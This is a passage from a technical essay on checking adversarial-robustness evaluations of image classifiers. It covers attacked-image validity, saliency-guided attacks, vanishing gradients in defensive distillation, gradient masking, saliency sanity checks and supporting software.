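Every score so far assumes that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

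By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. In the others, no object was clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

The correction has some weaknesses. Besides GPT-4, there were only three raters, all from the team that had built the network. They checked only the images that had fooled the network. Some of the 7,371 images it labelled "correctly" may no longer look to people like their original label, yet they still count in its favour. AutoAttack also perturbs images differently for each network, so removing invalid images leaves each network with its own test set, which makes comparison harder.

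An invalid image also doesn't show whether the network would have withstood a smaller change that left the object recognisable. The network's accuracy against recognisable changes therefore lies between 73.71%, if it would have failed on all 727 invalid images, and (7,371 + 727) / 10,000, or 80.98%, if it would have passed on all of them. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either 73.71% or 79.49% alone.

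A saliency-guided attack can narrow such a range because it changes the picture step by step. The evaluator can show people the successive versions and find where they stop giving the original label. If the classifier flips before that point, the flip is an error. If it has not flipped by then, it has passed the test, at least against this attack, and the photograph should stay in the total as one that never flipped. This method would also have improved the hardness scores, since the two highest caps let JSMA change more than a quarter of a digit's pixels, well beyond the level at which people's accuracy had fallen to 71%.

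## Checking that the score reflects the classifier and not the attack

A saliency-guided attack finds a change that flips the prediction, but a less visible change might have done the same. Write v*(x) for the least visible change that flips the prediction on image x, and v_a(x) for the visible change that attack a made. Then

v*(x) ≤ v_a(x)

The left side depends only on the classifier and the measure of visibility. The gap between the two sides also depends on the attack, and can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true minimum in LPIPS is 0.10 for classifier A and 0.15 for classifier B. If the saliency map is a poor guide to A, the attack may make three times the necessary change, so A scores 0.30. If the map suits B and the attack overshoots by only 20%, B scores 0.18. A then looks much harder to fool than B, although it is easier.

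### Run stronger attacks on the same images

An evaluator can tighten this bound by running several attacks and keeping the lowest score for each image. JSMA starts with no altered pixels and adds them, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and removes pixels from that set one at a time.

1. Search for a small L2 perturbation that reaches the target class by changing only the pixels that are still free.
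2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributes, by multiplying the change by the gradient at the altered image.
3. Fix the pixel that contributes least at its original value for the rest of the attack.

The attack ends when the L2 search can no longer reach the target. The gradient matters when choosing which pixels to remove in the second step, because removing those with the smallest changes instead gave L0 sizes 1.5 times as large.

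Carlini and Wagner compared the two attacks on 1,000 handwritten digits, with no cap on the number of altered pixels. The table gives the average number of pixels changed for the easiest target digit, a random one and the hardest one. The JSMA figures are for the version that uses logits.

| Target | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | JSMA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Random | 16 | 56 | 3.5 |
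| Hardest | 33 | 180 | 5.5 |

JSMA uses more pixels than necessary, and its excess grows with the difficulty of the task, so it also exaggerates the differences between targets. The hardest target needs about four times as many pixels as the easiest under the stronger attack, and nine times as many under JSMA. If JSMA always used three times as many pixels as necessary, its rankings would still be correct.

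When JSMA started from a blank image, some of the images it produced looked like the target digits. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own stronger attacks and could not recognise any of the digits. The network can classify an image as a digit without recognisable strokes, so the strokes in JSMA's images came partly from how JSMA searches.

To apply this check to visible change, the evaluator scores the stronger attacks' images with the same perceptual distance and requires them to reach the same final confidence. Suitable attacks include the random search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* and the combined minimum-norm attacks of Scionis and colleagues. The guided attack fails the check if the others often flip the prediction with less visible change, or flip images it failed to flip. The guided attack may still do better on some images, because minimum-norm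 attacks minimise a norm rather than visible change.

Running the attacks with more computation is another way to check for a loose bound. Scionis and colleagues ran their attacks with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and the order of the defences stayed the same in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. One exception was L0 on CIFAR-10, where a defence fell from third place to fourth when the attacks used more than 4,000 passes. Sparse attacks may therefore need more computation before the ranking is stable.

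The location of the changes can also depend on the attack. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an L1 attack with a different search method that uses almost the same norm (p = 1.01). On ordinary networks, the L1 attack concentrated its changes more on the salient parts of the object, but this difference largely disappeared on adversarially trained networks. If one attack fools a classifier by changing the object and another by changing the background, the location of the changes is weak evidence about the classifier alone.

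### Look for vanishing gradients

When gradients round to zero, the saliency map is zero everywhere and the classifier gets a perfect score of 1 on Papernot and colleagues' adversarial distance. This can happen even when the gradients are nonzero, because the map multiplies two of them. If each is 10⁻³⁰, the product is 10⁻⁶⁰, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can store (about 10⁻⁴⁵), so the computer records zero.

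The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and four co-authors proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same design, also dividing by T, to reproduce the first one's confidences. After training, the second network runs without the division.

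With T at 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The digit network's reported robustness, measured as the average share of pixels the attack had to change, rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But JSMA stopped at about 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%, so the new average mostly reflects that limit.

Papernot and his co-authors also measured the gradients on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images with the ordinary network and for 7,908 with the distilled one. This was a sign that the attack could not work, but they took it as evidence that distillation had made the network less sensitive to changes in its input.

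Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the failure to the size of the logits. Because training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average sum of their absolute values was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If one class's logit would normally lead another's by 5, it now leads by about 500, and the other class's confidence is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer rounds both this confidence and its gradient to zero.

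The test of distillation used the gradients of confidences, which can vanish when logits are large. Using the gradients of logits doesn't solve the problem, because JSMA also counts effects on classes that the classifier has no chance of choosing. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises an irrelevant class's logit from −40 to −20, JSMA rejects the pixel. Larger logits make such rejections more damaging to the attack.

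Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before taking the gradients of the confidences. They also scored single pixels by α − β instead of the usual product. On a distilled network, this attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels. They had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't prove that distillation makes a network weaker.

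The L0 attack in their other 2016 paper gives a better estimate of distillation's benefit. It succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. For a random target, distillation raised the average number of changed pixels from 16 to 19 on digits and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The gain was therefore less than a fifth, whereas the JSMA score had suggested it was ninefold. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that the defence "can now be evaded" and proposed a revised version.

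Gradients can also vanish without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on ballots that often gave one of their two classes a confidence of exactly 1. Because of limited numerical precision, the gradients of two of the networks then became zero during attacks, so these networks looked more robust than they were. A modified loss solved the problem. An evaluator should count the images with blank saliency maps and repeat the attack with rescaled logits. Putting all classifiers on a common confidence scale can reveal the same fault, and is advisable anyway before using a confidence threshold.

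### Signs that an attack is stuck

Gradient masking is a broader problem that includes vanishing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as occurring when the gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Such a gradient can be large and still lead an attack in the wrong direction.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists results that a working attack should produce. If any of the following happens instead, the evaluator should suspect the attack:

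- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Extra steps or a larger limit on the change do not raise the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change, when it could replace the whole picture.

Loosening a restriction should never make an attack less successful, so published success rates can reveal when an attack's search has failed. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, altered CIFAR-10 images while keeping the spread of the network's confidences close to its average for unaltered images. They succeeded on 83% of images when the spread could differ from that average by one standard deviation, 63% at half a standard deviation and 70% at a quarter. Any altered image that meets the strictest limit also meets the middle one.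 If all three tests used the same images, the middle test should therefore have succeeded on at least 70%, and its search missed successful alterations for at least 7% of the images.

The evaluator can also check whether the gradient is numerically correct. For a small step η in a direction v of length 1, the slope of the loss L should match the gradient:

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η ≈ v·∇L(x)

*DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, reports this check for ten random directions per image and three step sizes. The median length of the gradient was 1.67, and the mismatch between the two sides was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. These figures rule out a blank gradient, but the mismatch is hard to interpret without the size of the slope. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the slope along it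 would typically be about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. An absolute error of 0.01 would be larger than the slope itself. It is safer to report the relative error and to test the direction of the gradient as well.

A gradient can pass this test and still leave an attack stuck. To check for this, the evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence plotted the loss around an image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random direction at right angles to it. The surface was full of sharp spikes and small hollows where gradient descent would get stuck. An evaluator with many classifiers can automate part of this work. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) proposes six indicators that detect such failures during an attack and a procedure for fixing the failures, and tests them on more than 15 models.

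### Replace the map with random and reversed ones

An attack with a useful saliency map should do better than the same attack with a meaningless one. Shirian and Vadaei made this comparison in October 2026. Their attack is allowed to change the values in an image by 4/255 on average, and a randomly drawn cap, usually close to 12/255, limits the change at each pixel. The map only influences how the attack distributes the changes within these limits.

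To make the map, they take the gradient of the true class's logit on the unaltered image and average its absolute value over the three colours at each pixel. They limit the most extreme values and rescale the result so that the map M has an average of 1. The attack then maximises the classification loss plus λ times an allocation reward, which is approximately

R = (1/Db) · Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

Here D is the number of values in the image and b is the average budget. Changing a value with M = 3 by an amount a adds 2a to the sum, while the same change where M = 0.4 subtracts 0.6a. A uniform change adds nothing to the sum because the terms cancel. Subtracting 1, which Shirian and Vadaei call centring, therefore rewards the attack for moving its changes to influential pixels, not for making larger changes overall.

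The attack had a higher success rate than three gradient-based attacks with the same limits on all ten robust classifiers tested, which were for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It beat the best of the three by between 2.52 and 17.70 percentage points. It made 19% to 30% of its total change in the most influential tenth of the pixels, while the other attacks made about 11% of theirs there, close to an even spread.

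The gain could still have come from concentrating the changes, regardless of where. To test this, Shirian and Vadaei altered the map in several ways on one classifier per dataset. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each version fooled.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Map without centring | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
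| Randomly shuffled map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Real map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map contains no information about which pixels matter, but it still produced 31% to 43% of the real map's improvement over the version with no map. The rest of the improvement came from locating the influential pixels. On CIFAR-10, the reversed map did slightly better than the shuffled one, although it favoured the least influential pixels. Comparing the real map only with no map would therefore overstate the benefit of saliency.

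On CIFAR-10, concentrating the change in fewer pixels raised the success rate only up to a point. The rate peaked at 20.6% with λ at 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ at 1, while the share of the change in the top tenth of pixels kept rising. The search also missed some successful perturbations. Removing the cap on each pixel's change lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 19.6% to 18.3%, even though every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it.

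Shirian and Vadaei then adapted a specialised L1 attack, ℓ1-APGD, to the same limits and ran it on three of the ten classifiers, where it was much stronger than their own attack.

| Classifier | Guided attack | Adapted ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 18.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.0% | 69.0% |

The guided attack beat three general-purpose attacks but still overestimated Swin-L's robustness. An evaluator who used only this attack would report that Swin-L withstood it on 64% of these photographs, when at most 31% are safe within the same limits.

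Guidance also made the changes more visible by every perceptual distance computed. On ImageNet, the average LPIPS distance was 0.051 for the guided attack and about 0.042 for the three matched attacks. SSIM fell from about 0.95 to 0.94. The same pattern appeared on images where both attacks in a pair fooled the classifier, so it didn't arise only because the guided attack succeeded on harder images. A saliency map can therefore improve the success rate within an L1 budget while worsening the score for visible change.

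To check the visible-change score, the evaluator runs the full procedure with the real saliency map, a shuffled one and a reversed one, and compares the perceptual distances at which the predicted label changes. If the real map needs as much visible change as the shuffled one, the score is weak evidence of which pixels the classifier relies on. However, shuffling also breaks up clusters, and people may notice scattered changes less easily than clustered ones. Mirroring the map from left to right, or using the map of another photograph, keeps the changes clustered but puts them in the wrong places.

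### Test whether the map is stable

A map may also differ greatly between two nearly identical images. Take a classifier with two pixels and

lead(x) = max(3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂) − 1

At (0.51, 0.49) the first expression is larger, so the gradient is (3, 1) and pixel 1 ranks first. At (0.49, 0.51) the gradient is (1, 3) and pixel 2 ranks first. The lead is 1.02 in both cases, so changing each pixel by 0.02 reverses the map without changing the classifier's output.

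In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The deep networks still predicted the same class, but the most influential areas on the saliency map moved elsewhere. They searched for such changes deliberately, so ordinary noise will usually disturb a map less.

To measure stability, the evaluator can add random noise of at most 1/255 to an image, recompute the saliency map and count how many of the top 1% of pixels remain in the top 1%. The evaluator should then rerun the whole attack from the noisy copy. In the two-pixel example, both pixels are equally good starting points, so the score would stay the same even if the map changed. An unstable map is a problem when the amount of visible change needed for a flip also varies. If repeated runs on the same photograph give LPIPS scores between 0.10 and 0.20,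 an average difference of 0.03 between two classifiers may come from the choice of starting points.

A very stable map may hardly depend on the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until the whole network is random or in a single layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights must give a new map. If a method's map stays much the same, it reflects the structure of the picture, such as its edges, rather than what the network has learned.

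They also train a network on shuffled labels and check whether its maps differ from those of a properly trained one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of saliency methods, reports that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters and training data. This result fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation can approximately reproduce the input image.

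*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the test images. If a photograph contains a single object, a map of its edges and a map of what the classifier uses may look alike. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test because they highlighted the object that determined the label.

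The objection weakens the case against guided backpropagation as an explanation, but to guide an attack, a map must do more than highlight the right object. It must also separate the influential pixels within that object and show which changes favour another class. A more direct check is to attack the trained network using the map from the network with random weights, which keeps much of the picture's structure. If that map guides the attack as well as the trained network's own map does, the attack is probably benefiting from edges and contrast and not from anything specific to the classifier.

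### An early result that needed these checks

*Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*, the first version of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, tested a change of colour format as a defence. The 32-layer network took images in YUV, which describes each pixel by one brightness value (Y) and two colour values (U and V) instead of red, green and blue (RGB). The attack also took its steps in YUV and stopped once confidence exceeded 50%. Its changes to the images were visible, which Hendrycks and Gimpel presented as progress over networks trained on RGB images.

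They judged visibility by eye and gave no L2 figure for the RGB network. Their L2 figures compare two YUV classifiers, one with pooling and one without. Pooling here meant averaging two sets of softmax confidences. The average change was 2.44 with pooling and 1.75 without it.

Using YUV instead of RGB cannot by itself make a classifier harder to fool, because YUV is an invertible linear recoding of RGB. If u = Mx converts an RGB pixel x to YUV, a first layer with weights W computes Wu = (WM)x. So an RGB network with first-layer weights WM and the same later layers would give the same answer for every image, and the same smallest change to the picture would fool both networks. Training in YUV could still produce a different classifier, because the random starting weights and the training steps have different effects in the two formats.

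The attacker's steps are another possible explanation. The usual conversion back to RGB is

R = Y + 1.14V, G = Y − 0.395U − 0.581V, B = Y + 2.032U

Suppose the lead depends only on the red value of one pixel. Gradient descent in RGB lowers red by 0.1 and leaves green and blue unchanged. In YUV the gradient is (1, 0, 1.14), so a step changes Y and V together. When red has fallen by 0.1, blue has fallen by 0.043 and green by 0.015. The Euclidean length of the change in RGB is then 0.110 instead of 0.100, although the classifier is the same.

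A difference of 10% would hardly make an invisible change obvious. Step size could matter more, because a step of length 0.1 in YUV can have any length from about 0.12 to 0.23 in RGB, depending on its direction. Large steps overshoot the point where the prediction flips. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the classifier, an evaluator would train one network in each format, attack both with steps in RGB and with steps in YUV, and score all four sets of images in RGB. If visibility depended on the format of the attack, the attack would be responsible, but if it depended on the format used in training, the classifiers themselves would differ.

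The result for pooling has a similar weakness, because averaging changes when the attack stops. If one set of confidences gives the wrong class 90% and the other gives it 5%, the average is 47.5% and the attack continues, although the first set alone would have ended it. The wrong class may already have the highest average confidence at that point, so some of the 39% increase in L2 could come from changes made after the classification flipped. Recording L2 at the flip would show how much.

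The later version of the paper turned to detecting adversarial images, mainly with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA describes each image as a mixture of patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across the training images. Adversarial images contained unusual amounts of the patterns that normally vary least. On three datasets, the detector perfectly separated clean images from those altered in a single step. On MNIST, every image altered this way was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean ones.

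Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the image borders. MNIST digits have a black border whose pixels almost never vary, and the last 74 patterns together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A pattern with a variance of 10⁻³⁰ has a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁵, so a change of 0.01 is ten trillion standard deviations. Ordinary attacks slightly brighten the border, which the detector picks up.

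Carlini and Wagner's attack left no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, where images have no such border. On MNIST, they evaded the detector by leaving the rarely varying patterns unchanged. The detection claim therefore depended on the attacks used and on a quirk of MNIST, so any visible-change score measured only on MNIST needs a second test on photographs.

### Software for the checks

Captum, an open-source PyTorch library from Meta, computes plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and several other saliency maps. It can also measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, and it includes basic gradient attacks. Its plain gradient map discards the signs by default, so an evaluator who needs to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel has to change that setting. Captum does not measure how visible a change is to people.

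XAITK-Saliency, from the software company Kitware, can make saliency maps by hiding parts of an image and recording how the classifier's output changes. This needs no gradients, so it offers an independent map when gradients vanish, but the map depends on the size of the hidden patches and what covers them. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) applies realistic changes such as blur, noise and camera effects at different strengths. Together, the tools can show how accuracy and saliency maps change as image quality declines. NRTK doesn't search for the smallest change that fools a classifier, so good results under blur or noise are not evidence of robustness to an attacker.

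Attacks and perceptual distances come in separate packages. Carlini and Wagner used the version of JSMA in CleverHans, a library of attacks, and made it 50 times faster. Shirian and Vadaei took a minimum-norm attack from Foolbox and scored the altered images with the LPIPS and PIQ packages. To measure how much an image has visibly changed when the classifier confidently changes its label, an evaluator still has to write the loop that connects a saliency map, an attack, a stopping rule and a perceptual distance.
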